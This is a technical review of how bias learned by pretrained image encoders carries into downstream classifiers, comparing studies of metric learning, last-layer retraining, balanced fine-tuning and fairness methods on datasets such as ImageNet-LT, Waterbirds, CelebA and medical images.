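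On Labeled Faces in the Wild, domain-independent training with the margin loss left an accuracy gap of 0.095 between racial groups, compared with 0.012 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.038 for a random forest. White faces, the largest group, had the lowest accuracy with the random forest, so a method that tilts predictions towards the smaller groups would probably widen that gap.

### Where the extra photographs came from

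One feature of the design that might have affected the gaps themselves is the source of the extra training images. Each common bird species received roughly 30% more images, but the balanced control had already used the whole training half of the collection. The extra images must have been copies, photographs from the test half, or photographs from elsewhere, and the paper doesn't say which.

Duplicate images would be fairly harmless. With duplicates, the common species would have had no more variety than in the control, so any improvement would have to come from the encoder giving less weight to the rare species.

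If the encoder was trained on photographs from the test half that also stayed in the test set, they would make up about three in ten test photographs of common species. If the classifier got all of those right, logistic regression's accuracy on common birds would rise from 0.82 to about 0.87 without any real improvement. The measured rise, to 0.86, is within that range, as are the rises for the random forest and the support vector machine.

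This worst case can't explain why the rare species did worse than in the control, because nothing similar happened to their test photographs. The rare species' losses are firmer evidence of inherited bias than the gaps, which also include the common species' improvement. The support vector machine's smallest gap, 0.043, is the most open to doubt because the rare species lost so little there.

### Photographs that the encoder had already fitted

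The other feature is the overlap between the encoder's training photographs and the classifier's. An encoder pulls the photographs it trains on into tight clusters. The control encoder had trained on all the photographs used to train the classifier. The unbalanced encoder had trained on all the classifier's photographs of common species but only about a tenth of those of rare species.

In the classifier's training data, the common species formed tighter clusters than they would on new photographs, while the rare species were spread about as widely as they would be on new photographs. Comparing with the control doesn't remove this difference, because in the control all the species were clustered too tightly.

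A simple example shows how this could distort a gap. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with the common species centred at 0 and the rare one at 2. On new photographs, both have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the embedding is equally good for both. The best boundary is at 1, which gives each species an error of 4.8%. But in the training photographs, the encoder has reduced the common species' standard deviation to 0.3, while the rare species' is still 0.6. A classifier that assumes new photographs will have these same standard deviations puts the boundary at about 0.73. On new photographs, its error is 11.3% for the common species and 1.7% for the rare one.

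In this example, the design favours the rare species, so the experiment could have hidden some of the bias that users would inherit. The effect would be strongest for classifiers that respond to the edges or widths of the classes, and it might partly explain why the support vector machine's gaps are small. The effect isn't necessarily in this direction for every classifier, though, and the published figures aren't enough to determine its size.

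The cleanest test would be to train the classifier on photographs the encoder has never seen, for both common and rare species. This is also closer to how people use a downloaded encoder, since they usually use their own images.

### The public claims

A March 2022 MIT news article by Zewe made much stronger claims about the results than the tables support. It called the bias "impossible to fix later on", even with advanced fairness methods and a balanced dataset. Dullerud told Zewe that performance gaps of at least 20 percent remained after retraining on balanced data.

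For accuracy on the birds, that is true of only 4 of the 21 combinations of encoder and classifier, and all four use random forests. Every gap with logistic regression or a support vector machine is smaller. The macro recall gaps are all above 20 points, but so are those in the controls, which had no imbalance to inherit.

The supplement also conflicts with the claim that fairness methods can't help, because it reports an accuracy gap of 0.003 after domain-independent training. Macro averaging may have obscured this result. After the repair, the recall gaps on the birds were still between 0.177 and 0.415, but the controls had gaps of about 0.36, so this needn't mean the repair failed. All the gaps except Proxy-NCA's were below the control level.

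The study's balanced controls covered only birds and cars, although Zewe's article opens with the example of a dataset that has far more light-skinned than dark-skinned faces. The experiments also kept the encoder frozen, so they provide no evidence about what fine-tuning can repair, even though Dullerud called the findings "quite scary" because companies release embedding models that other people then fine-tune.

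## Cases where retraining only the classifier restores performance

Domain-independent training nearly closed the performance gap between rare and common birds without changing the encoder. Researchers in two other lines of work trained a network on unbalanced images, froze the encoder and fitted a new last layer to balanced data. They also found that much of the poor performance on scarce images came from the old last layer.

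### Rare classes

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and many classes have few. Their main dataset, ImageNet-LT, is a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of 5 to 1,280 images each. They also used Places-LT (365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980 images each) and iNaturalist 2018 (8,142 species, with naturally uneven numbers of images). The test images are balanced by class.

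Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and classifier train together, usually for 90 passes through the data. The researchers then freeze the encoder, reset the classifier to random weights and train it for 10 more passes. The stages differ in how often each class comes up. The chance that the next image belongs to class j is

p_j = n_j^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q,

where n_j is the number of training images in the class. The first stage uses q = 1, so the largest class in ImageNet-LT comes up 256 times as often as the smallest. The second uses q = 0, which makes all classes equally likely. It adds no new images, so the same five photographs of a rare class simply appear more often.

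Kang and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no retraining. In the original classifier, frequent classes tend to have longer weight vectors, which gives them higher scores. The researchers divided each vector w_j by ‖w_j‖^τ, with τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.7, their setting for ImageNet-LT, a vector twice as long as another ends up only 1.23 times as long.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Frequent classes have more than 100 training images, medium ones 20 to 100, and rare ones fewer than 20.

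| Dataset | Classifier | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Original | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | Retrained | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-LT | Rescaled | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Original | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| Places-LT | Retrained | 42.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 36.7 |
| Places-LT | Rescaled | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
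| iNaturalist | Original | 75.7 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| iNaturalist | Retrained | 73.2 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| iNaturalist | Rescaled | 71.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Rescaling the classifier's weights quadrupled accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT without further training. The embeddings must therefore have contained information about those classes that the original classifier used poorly. Kang and colleagues conclude that "data imbalance might not be an issue in learning high-quality representations". However, after the classifier was retrained, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare classes was still 34 points on ImageNet-LT, 17 on Places-LT and 7 on iNaturalist.

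Freezing the encoder also worked better than training it further. Fine-tuning the whole network at the usual learning rate, presumably with the same class-balanced sampling, gave an overall accuracy of 46.3% on ImageNet-LT. A learning rate a tenth as large gave 48.8%. Training only the classifier gave 49.5%, as well as the best accuracy on rare classes. A likely reason is that an encoder with millions of weights can memorise a few photographs that are shown repeatedly. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work with new images of the rare classes.

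Kang and colleagues compared the retrained classifier with the original, but not with a network trained on balanced data. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*. They drew a class-balanced training set from the full ImageNet, about the same size as ImageNet-LT, or roughly 116 images per class. The network trained on ImageNet-LT scored 45.5%, and retraining its classifier raised this to 49.9%. The network trained on balanced data scored 57.3%, so retraining recovered 4.4 of the 11.8 points lost to imbalance.

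The shortfall on the rare classes is probably much larger. In the same experiment, the retrained classifier scored 62.6% on frequent classes and 26.7% on rare ones. If the rare classes are about as hard as the others, a network trained on balanced data would score about 57% on them, 30 points more than the retrained classifier. Only part of that shortfall comes from the encoder, because the balanced network's classifier also learned from about 116 images of each class, while the retrained one had fewer than 20 of each rare class.

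Some direct evidence indicates that the encoder matters. Nam, Jang and Lee (2023), in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations*, improved an encoder by averaging its weights over the later part of training. With the original classifier, this made little difference on ImageNet-LT. With a retrained classifier, accuracy on frequent, medium and rare classes was 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than with the ordinary encoder. A poor classifier can therefore hide differences between encoders.

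### Balanced softmax

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested whether retraining still helps when the first stage already corrects for class frequency. Their loss, balanced softmax, includes each class's share of the training images, π_c:

L = −log( π_y·exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_c π_c·exp(ℓ_c) ),

where ℓ_c is the network's score for class c and y is the true class. Because π_c already favours frequent classes during training, the scores don't have to. At test time, the network uses the scores alone.

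The researchers then froze the encoder and continued training the classifier with the same loss and images, but in class-balanced batches. The table gives accuracy in percent. In this version of CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

| Dataset | Training | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Ordinary loss | 68.8 | 47.0 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
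| ImageNet-LT | Balanced softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced softmax, then retraining | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Ordinary loss | 39.2 | 18.5 | 6.6 | 21.4 |
| Places-LT | Balanced softmax | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Places-LT | Balanced softmax, then retraining | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary loss | 65.9 | 36.2 | 9.9 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Balanced softmax | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
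| CIFAR-100 | Balanced softmax, then retraining | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |

Retraining the classifier raised accuracy on rare classes in all 24 pairs of runs, three for each of eight combinations of dataset and imbalance. But much of the narrowing of the gap between frequent and rare classes came from frequent classes doing worse. On ImageNet-LT, the gap shrank from 25.4 points to 9.4 because accuracy fell 9.1 points on frequent classes and rose 6.9 on rare ones. Overall accuracy fell. After retraining, rare classes were about two points ahead of frequent ones on Places-LT but still 32 points behind on CIFAR-100.

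The method may be correcting for class frequency twice. With class-balanced batches, the loss is lowest when π_c·exp(ℓ_c) is proportional to the probability of class c in a world where all classes are equally common. The score used at test time would then be

ℓ_c = log P_balanced(c | z) − log π_c + constant,

and subtracting log π_c gives rare classes an extra advantage. The classifier can only approximate this solution, because it limits every score to between −30 and 30, but the results lean the way the formula predicts. A small gap between frequent and rare classes can therefore come from a tilted classifier and is weak evidence that the embedding is unbiased. Terven and colleagues had no encoder trained on balanced data, so their figures don't show how much accuracy the rare classes are still missing.

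The researchers also tried to make up for missing images by adding artificial points to the embedding near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy on rare classes from 25.1% to 20.7%. They attribute the drop to the artificial points ending up close to frequent classes, since the class most easily confused with a rare one is often a frequent one.

### Spurious associations

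*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applies a similar method to a different kind of bias. In Waterbirds, the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, only about 1% of the images show blond men. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of label and attribute.

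Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works like this:

1. Train a ResNet-50 that already has ImageNet weights on all the training images, with no correction for imbalance.
2. Discard its last layer and compute embeddings for a separate, usually much smaller set of images with known groups.
3. Keep every image of the scarcest combination in that set, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
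4. Fit logistic regression to these embeddings, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The penalty matters because the new layer has few training images. On Waterbirds, the layer trains on about 500, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on both datasets. The researchers also tried other ways of retraining the last layer, including Kang and colleagues' method, which balances by class.

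| Images for retraining | Balanced by | How | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | – | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Encoder's training images | Class | Repeated draws | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Encoder's training images | Class and group combined | Repeated draws | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Encoder's training images | Class and group combined | Discarding the surplus | 90.2% | 80.7% |
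| Held-out images | Class and group combined | Repeated draws | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Held-out images | Class and group combined | Discarding the surplus | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Balancing by class did little because most blond people in the balanced data were still women, and most waterbirds were still on water. Discarding surplus images worked much better than drawing scarce ones repeatedly. Some of that difference may come from the penalty and the averaging, which the researchers used only when discarding images. But discarding gave 86.0% on CelebA with held-out images even without the penalty, so the penalty explains little of the difference on that dataset.

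Retraining the last layer on held-out images gave worst-group accuracy 2.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 7.6 points higher on CelebA than retraining it on the encoder's own training images. To test whether this was because the encoder fits its own training images closely, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the scarce combinations from the encoder's training data and used those images only to retrain the last layer. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was only 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Retraining raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%. The CelebA result was eight points better than when the encoder had also trained on the blond men. This is good evidence that using the same images to train the encoder and the classifier can distort results, as it may have done in the bird experiment.

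One of their experiments measured how much accuracy was still lost after they retrained the classifier. They coloured handwritten digits so that each class had a usual colour, and varied how often that colour appeared. A network trained with no link between colour and class reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Training images in the usual colour | Before retraining | After retraining | Shortfall from 94.5% |
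|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 1.9 points |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 2.9 points |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 14.1 points |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 17.2 points |

Retraining the last layer restored almost all the lost accuracy unless the association was nearly perfect. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% after retraining, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary network trained on a version of the dataset with no link between bird and background. This comparison is loose because the two figures come from separate experiments and the network trained on the balanced version kept its original last layer. CelebA has no such control, but its worst-group accuracy was still three percentage points below the average after retraining.

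### When a new last layer is not enough

According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), last-layer retraining depends on the encoder having learned both the core and the spurious features, and on the original last layer relying too heavily on the spurious ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues found several cases where the encoder was inadequate. In one, they trained it on Waterbirds from scratch, without ImageNet weights, and retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The same procedure reached 85.0% on CelebA. Waterbirds probably did worse because it has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few for a network to learn what birds look like.

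The method also works poorly when the spurious feature perfectly predicts the label and is much easier to learn. In one test, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always predicted the label. Retraining the classifier then gave about the same accuracy as retraining it on an encoder trained only on digits, which was 61.4%, against 50% for guessing.

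Retraining only the last layer can also fall short in a large network, even with plenty of data. Networks trained on ImageNet often recognise objects by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, a ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on 1.2 million images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

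Retraining only the classifier can work less well when the encoder never trained on the biased data. With an encoder trained only on ImageNet, retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. Encoders trained on the biased data did better on both datasets, by 15 points on CelebA. The CelebA encoders had learned more about hair colour, even though their original classifiers used that information badly.

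Researchers are still working out why last-layer retraining works so well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested an explanation based on neural collapse. Held-out images do not collapse to one point per class, so training on them could produce a widest-margin boundary that ignores the spurious feature. The results did not support this explanation, and the paper attributes the method's success mainly to better group balance in the held-out images.

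Whitening the embeddings before training the classifier may also help, as the title of *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) indicates. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the numbers in an embedding uncorrelated and equal in variance. It is normally reversible, so any benefit must come from a better-fitted classifier.

### Why the bird and car gaps persisted

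Dullerud and colleagues also froze an encoder and trained a new classifier on balanced data, but their experiment differed from the other two in several ways.

| | Dullerud and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce in the encoder's data | Whole classes | Whole classes | Combinations of class and attribute |
| Encoder's loss | Mostly compares embeddings with each other | Classifies images | Classifies images |
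| Images for the new classifier | About ten times as many per rare class as the encoder had | The encoder's own images, with rare classes drawn more often | Held-out images, in the main version |
| Main comparison | Encoder trained on balanced data | Original classifier | Original classifier |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study used for comparison. A new classifier can be far better than the one it replaces and still be worse than it would be on a balanced encoder's embeddings. On ImageNet-LT, retraining gained 4.4 points but left the network 7.4 points short of balanced training. Metric learning usually produces no classifier to replace, so Dullerud and colleagues measured only the remaining gap to a balanced encoder. For the encoder trained with the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling, that gap on the rare birds was about 8 points with logistic regression and one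 or two with a support vector machine.

The more hopeful study has the larger gap between frequent and rare classes. After retraining, the gap was 34 points on ImageNet-LT, while logistic regression on the birds never had a gap above about 18. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but they don't show that metric learning produces fairer embeddings, because ImageNet-LT is much more unbalanced.

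The encoder's training loss also affects how much retraining the classifier can help. A network trained as a classifier on unbalanced data develops a last layer that favours frequent classes, and much of the improvement on ImageNet-LT came from correcting this. The bird classifiers did not have this problem because they were trained on balanced data from the start, so any excess gap they showed came from the embedding or from how they used it.

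How well retraining works also depends on what was scarce in the encoder's training data. The Waterbirds training data include 1,113 waterbirds, but only 56 are on land. An encoder can learn what waterbirds look like from all 1,113, so the new last layer only has to stop relying on the background. A rare species in the bird experiment had about three photographs in total. Training the classifier on balanced data can't make up for the encoder's lack of training on that species, which may be why retraining restored performance more fully for Waterbirds than for rare classes.

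The source of the classifier's images can't explain why the bird gaps persisted. Most of the photographs of rare species used to train the bird classifiers were new to the encoder, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that new images help. The bird experiment had a more favourable design in this respect than the experiment by Kang and colleagues, who could only reuse the same few images.

How the encoder's training batches were sampled might explain some of the gap. Metric learning usually samples rare classes as often as common ones. Kang and colleagues found that this kind of sampling produced worse encoders than sampling every image with equal probability. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-LT, accuracy on rare classes after retraining was 14.9% when the encoder's training was class-balanced and 26.7% when it was not. Those encoders were trained as classifiers, so the effect may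 not carry over to metric learning.

Researchers could use existing data to train one encoder on ImageNet-LT and another on a balanced set of the same size, then fit the same classifier to both using new, class-balanced images from the full ImageNet. The difference in accuracy on the rare classes would show how much of the estimated 30-point shortfall comes from the encoder and how much from the classifier's lack of images.

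## Learned associations, with the encoder frozen or updated

Training a new last layer can stop a classifier from relying on a spurious association, but it does not change a frozen encoder that learned the association. Two studies tested how much of such an association carries over to a new task, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that it can persist even when the new training data are balanced. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) concluded in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fairly small changes to the new data can correct it.

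### What training on new images leaves unchanged

Salman and colleagues start with a linear classifier. Its weights w come from a large first dataset, and someone then continues training it on a small second one. For an image x with label y, one step of training with the logistic loss changes the weights to

w′ = w − η(σ(w·x) − y)·x,

where η is the step size. The change is always a multiple of x. Now take a direction v at right angles to every new image, so that v·x = 0. Then

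v·w′ = v·w − η(σ(w·x) − y)(v·x) = v·w.

Training, however long, does not change the classifier's sensitivity to v. If an image consists of d numbers and there are n new images, with n smaller than d, the same is true of at least d − n independent directions.

Suppose an image has three numbers, and the third is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. The first dataset gave this number a weight of 2. If no new image contains a square, the weight stays at 2, and adding a square to a picture that scored 0.50 raises its score to σ(2), or 0.88. Balancing the classes doesn't change this. (Weight decay would slowly shrink the old weight, but the argument leaves it out.)

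This argument doesn't apply directly to a linear probe, because its last layer is trained from scratch, but the association can still survive in the encoder. If the encoder learned to associate yellow squares with dogs, adding a yellow square to any photograph moves its embedding towards those of dogs, and the new classifier receives that altered embedding.

### A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

To test this on real networks, Salman and colleagues planted an association between dogs and yellow squares in ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 classes. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs and left the labels unchanged. They trained one ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on the modified dataset and another on the original. Then they adapted both to new datasets whose training images had no squares.

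They measured sensitivity to the square with a score borrowed from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data:

attack success rate = Pr(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y),

where C is the classifier and T adds the square. If a classifier labels 800 test photographs correctly and gets 200 of those wrong once they carry a square, the rate is 25%. A square can also cover up something important, so the rate need not be zero even for the network trained on clean images. The difference between the two networks is the part due to the planted association, much like an excess gap.

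With a frozen encoder, the rate was higher across a range of new datasets for the network that had trained on images with squares. With full fine-tuning, it was still higher, but by less. Putting squares on more of the dogs made the original network more sensitive to squares, but the sensitivity of the adapted classifiers showed no clear trend. The strength of an association in a released model may therefore be a poor predictor of its strength in a classifier adapted from that model.

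The researchers then added squares to the new training images at random, equally often in every class, so that a square no longer helped predict the label. This removed the effect with full fine-tuning but did not fully remove it with a frozen encoder, probably because the numbers in the embedding that change when a square is present also help to tell the new classes apart, so the classifier can't simply ignore them.

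Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test on CIFAR-10 with other network designs. The effect also appeared in these designs when the encoders were frozen, but under full fine-tuning they were all more robust than ResNet-18. The encoders described as frozen had fixed weights, but the running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values could still adapt to the new images.

### Dogs with people, old men and chain-link fences

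The researchers also tested more natural associations than the one between yellow squares and dogs. In one experiment, they trained an encoder to tell dogs from cats on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, choosing images in which people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then adapted it using 485 new photographs of each animal without people. The classifiers remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. The new data were balanced by class, but nothing in them contradicted the link between people and dogs.

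In the experiment on CelebA faces, the task was to tell young faces from old ones, and the encoder's training data linked age to gender. This was a harder test because some of the new data did contradict that link.

| Training set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with the association | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Encoder without it (control) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
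| New data: women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| New data: mostly women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| New data: equal numbers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With all three sets of new data, and with the encoder either frozen or fully fine-tuned, the classifier was more sensitive to gender when it was built on the encoder with the association than on the control. (The paper's main text labels one graph as the set with equal numbers and the appendix labels it as the set with 80% women, but the appendix reports results for all three sets.) The set in the table's last row is balanced by combination of class and group, the strictest kind of balance, so its result is the paper's best evidence that balancing the new data doesn't always remove a learned association.

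Salman and colleagues also looked for associations that nobody had planted. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet tends to predict "chainlink fence" for any picture overlaid with a chain-like pattern, and "tennis ball" for one with a yellow circle. The researchers adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and added the patterns to the test images. The predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether or not the encoder was frozen. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift. This comparison is less controlled than the others, because the two networks differ in everything one of them learned from ImageNet, not just in these two associations.

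### How many new images it takes

Wang and Russakovsky always updated every layer of their ResNet-50 networks. They trained one encoder to classify the people in CelebA as men or women, which should make its gender associations as strong as possible. They trained three control encoders to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all four to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each, and measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

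The encoder trained on gender gave more biased results than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

Two properties of an attribute helped to explain the difference. The first is its correlation with gender in the new data:

correlation level = (women with the attribute) / (women and men with the attribute).

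If the data contain equal numbers of women and men, 50% means no link. The other property is salience, or how easy gender is to learn compared with the attribute. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on images in which the two always coincided, then tested it on all four combinations to see which it had learned better. For example, eyeglasses are easier to learn than gender, and a slightly open mouth is harder.

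In a regression on the 11 attributes, each at its natural correlation level and at 80%, the encoder's bias mattered more when the correlation was stronger and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. The coefficients were 2.19 for correlation strength (95% interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for the relative ease of learning gender (0.27 to 2.34). Both intervals are wide, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

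The number of new images also mattered. For earrings, the difference between the gender encoder and a control disappeared at about 512 images. For bags under the eyes, which are more strongly linked to gender and harder to learn, it took about 4,096. Even with no difference between the encoders, classifiers built on both could still be biased, because the new data had their own links to gender.

More data did not always help. In an appendix, Wang and Russakovsky ranked COCO photographs by how well the objects in them predict a person's gender and kept the top half. Training on 10,000 of these images instead of 1,000 widened the difference between the gender encoder and the control. The researchers suggest that a network keeps the association because it is useful on such skewed data. Training on new images removes an association only if it no longer helps predict their labels.

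### Changing the mix of new images

Wang and Russakovsky next asked whether a user could keep a pretrained encoder's accuracy but remove its bias by choosing different training images. For bags under the eyes, they set the correlation level in the test data to 20%, so that four out of five people with bags were men, and varied the level in the training data. All the sets had equal numbers of women and men.

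In a set of 1,000 images where half the people have bags under their eyes, a level of 20% means 100 women and 400 men with bags, and 400 women and 100 men without. Raising the level to 40% means swapping 100 men with bags for women with bags, and 100 women without bags for men without. If new photographs are hard to get, giving more weight to the scarce combinations has a similar effect.

These are the results for MoCo, an encoder trained without labels, after fine-tuning on 1,024 images.

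| Correlation level in training data | AUC, different images | Gap in false positives, different images | AUC, reweighted images | Gap in false positives, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test data) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

When the researchers used different images, moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by two fifths and barely lowered the AUC. Reweighting was less effective, perhaps because it adds no new faces. For chairs in COCO, an encoder trained to recognise places had a gap of −0.024 at a level of 20% and −0.002 at 40%, with an AUC of 0.84 at both levels. With only 128 images of faces, reducing the gap took larger changes in the mix.

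The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from the encoder and how much came from the new data. Much of the −0.46 may come from fine-tuning on images in which four out of five people with bags under their eyes are men. The result is still useful in practice, because a user can reduce the total bias without knowing where it came from.

Even at 40%, women are a minority of the people with bags in the table, so these data still lean towards men, though less than the test data do. Wang and Russakovsky also tried levels up to 100%, and they advise users to be willing to over-correct at times.

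A small example shows why balance may not be enough with a frozen encoder. Let y be +1 for diseased eyes and −1 for healthy ones, and let a be +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2. The embedding has two numbers,

m = y + a + ε and v = a + δ,

where ε and δ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder has mixed the group into its measure of disease, and the only separate record of the group is imprecise. The classifier is linear, fitted by least squares.

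| Share of diseased eyes from group 2 in training data | The classifier flags an eye when | Diseased eyes missed, group 1 | Diseased eyes missed, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced by combination) | 2m − v > 0 | 9.0% | 32.7% |
| 75% (tilted) | m − v > 0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |

In both rows, healthy eyes have the reverse mix of groups. With balanced data, the score 2m − v equals 2y + a plus noise, so the group still affects it. Subtracting more of v would remove the group's effect but add noise, which would lower accuracy on balanced data. On the tilted data, removing the group's effect is worth the added noise, so the score becomes y plus noise. This score treats both groups alike, but the error on balanced test data rises from 20.9% to 24.0%. When an encoder records the disease and the group as separate numbers, as in the earlier example with two cameras, balanced data are enough to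 remove the group's effect.

### Types and regions missing from the encoder's data

In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky treated two attributes, such as blond hair and brown hair, as types of one category, "light hair". One encoder had learned only the first type and another only the second. The researchers fine-tuned both to recognise the whole category, with equal numbers of positive examples of each type, and compared how well the two encoders recognised the second type.

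Across 12 such pairs, the encoder that had missed the second type had an AUC 0.124 lower with 128 new images and 0.036 lower with 1,024. The latter difference was small but still significant. These differences approximate the excess gap that remains when the data are balanced and every layer is free to change.

Raising the share of positive examples that were of the missing type from 10% to 30% was often enough to match the other encoder at 10%. This worked for 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images and for 8 with 1,024 images.

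They then tried the same remedy on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. They fine-tuned an ImageNet encoder on 128 images of 15 kinds of object. COCO, whose photographs come largely from richer regions, supplied 90% of the images, and Dollar Street supplied 10%. The encoder's accuracy on Dollar Street was 8.4%, counting an answer as correct if the right object was among the top five guesses. An encoder trained on GeoDE, a deliberately diverse collection, reached 13.1%. When 20% of the fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet encoder reached 21.7%.

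That means about 13 more photographs from Dollar Street helped more than switching encoders. But all these scores are very low. Five random guesses among 15 objects would be right a third of the time, so the networks presumably had a longer list of possible labels. The comparison also includes the extra photographs only for the ImageNet encoder, so it doesn't show that the choice of encoder stops mattering.

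### Why the two papers disagree

Wang and Russakovsky say that Salman and colleagues probably reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. The yellow square experiment supports this, since spreading the squares evenly removed the effect only with full fine-tuning. But freezing layers can't be the whole explanation, because the associations persisted in the dog and face experiments even when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer.

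The dog result probably arose because the new photographs contained no people, so nothing in training pushed the network to change how it responds to people. Wang and Russakovsky's new data, by contrast, always included both women and men.

The result for faces is harder to explain. The new data were fully balanced, every layer could change, and there were 10,000 images, more than twice as many as the hardest attribute in Wang and Russakovsky's test had needed. One difference is that Salman and colleagues' encoder had already learned the link being tested, between gender and age, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognise gender but not to connect it with earrings or hair colour. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned for only about 200 updates (20 passes through 10,000 images in batches of 1,024) and used a single learning rate, while Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best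 one.

The papers also define success differently. Salman and colleagues look for any extra sensitivity compared with a control, and some can remain after training on balanced data. Wang and Russakovsky look for a mix of images that brings the total gap close to zero, which may be possible even if the encoder still carries the association. A user who can skew the new data has an option that the balanced experiments did not test.

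### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies give less reason to expect full fine-tuning on balanced data to work by itself. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with classifiers trained on skin lesions or chest X-rays, fine-tuned them on separate images with equal numbers from each group and the same share of each diagnosis, and tested them on images from other collections. These are the equalized-odds gaps for ResNet-50.

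| Groups and test images | Original classifier | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.113 |
| Skin tone, DDI | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| Age, CheXpert | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Age, NIH | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

Fine-tuning every layer on balanced data barely changed three of the gaps and increased the fourth. For skin tone, updating only the last layer worked better, but the last-layer method was also designed to promote fairness, so the improvement may not come only from the choice of layers. The skin classifiers were also poor to begin with. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the AUC was 0.586 both before and after full fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning hardly changed the network. Adding a penalty for unfairness to full fine-tuning reduced the gap on that dataset to 0.123. *AIM-Fair* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning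 on synthetic images made a biased model fairer but less accurate.

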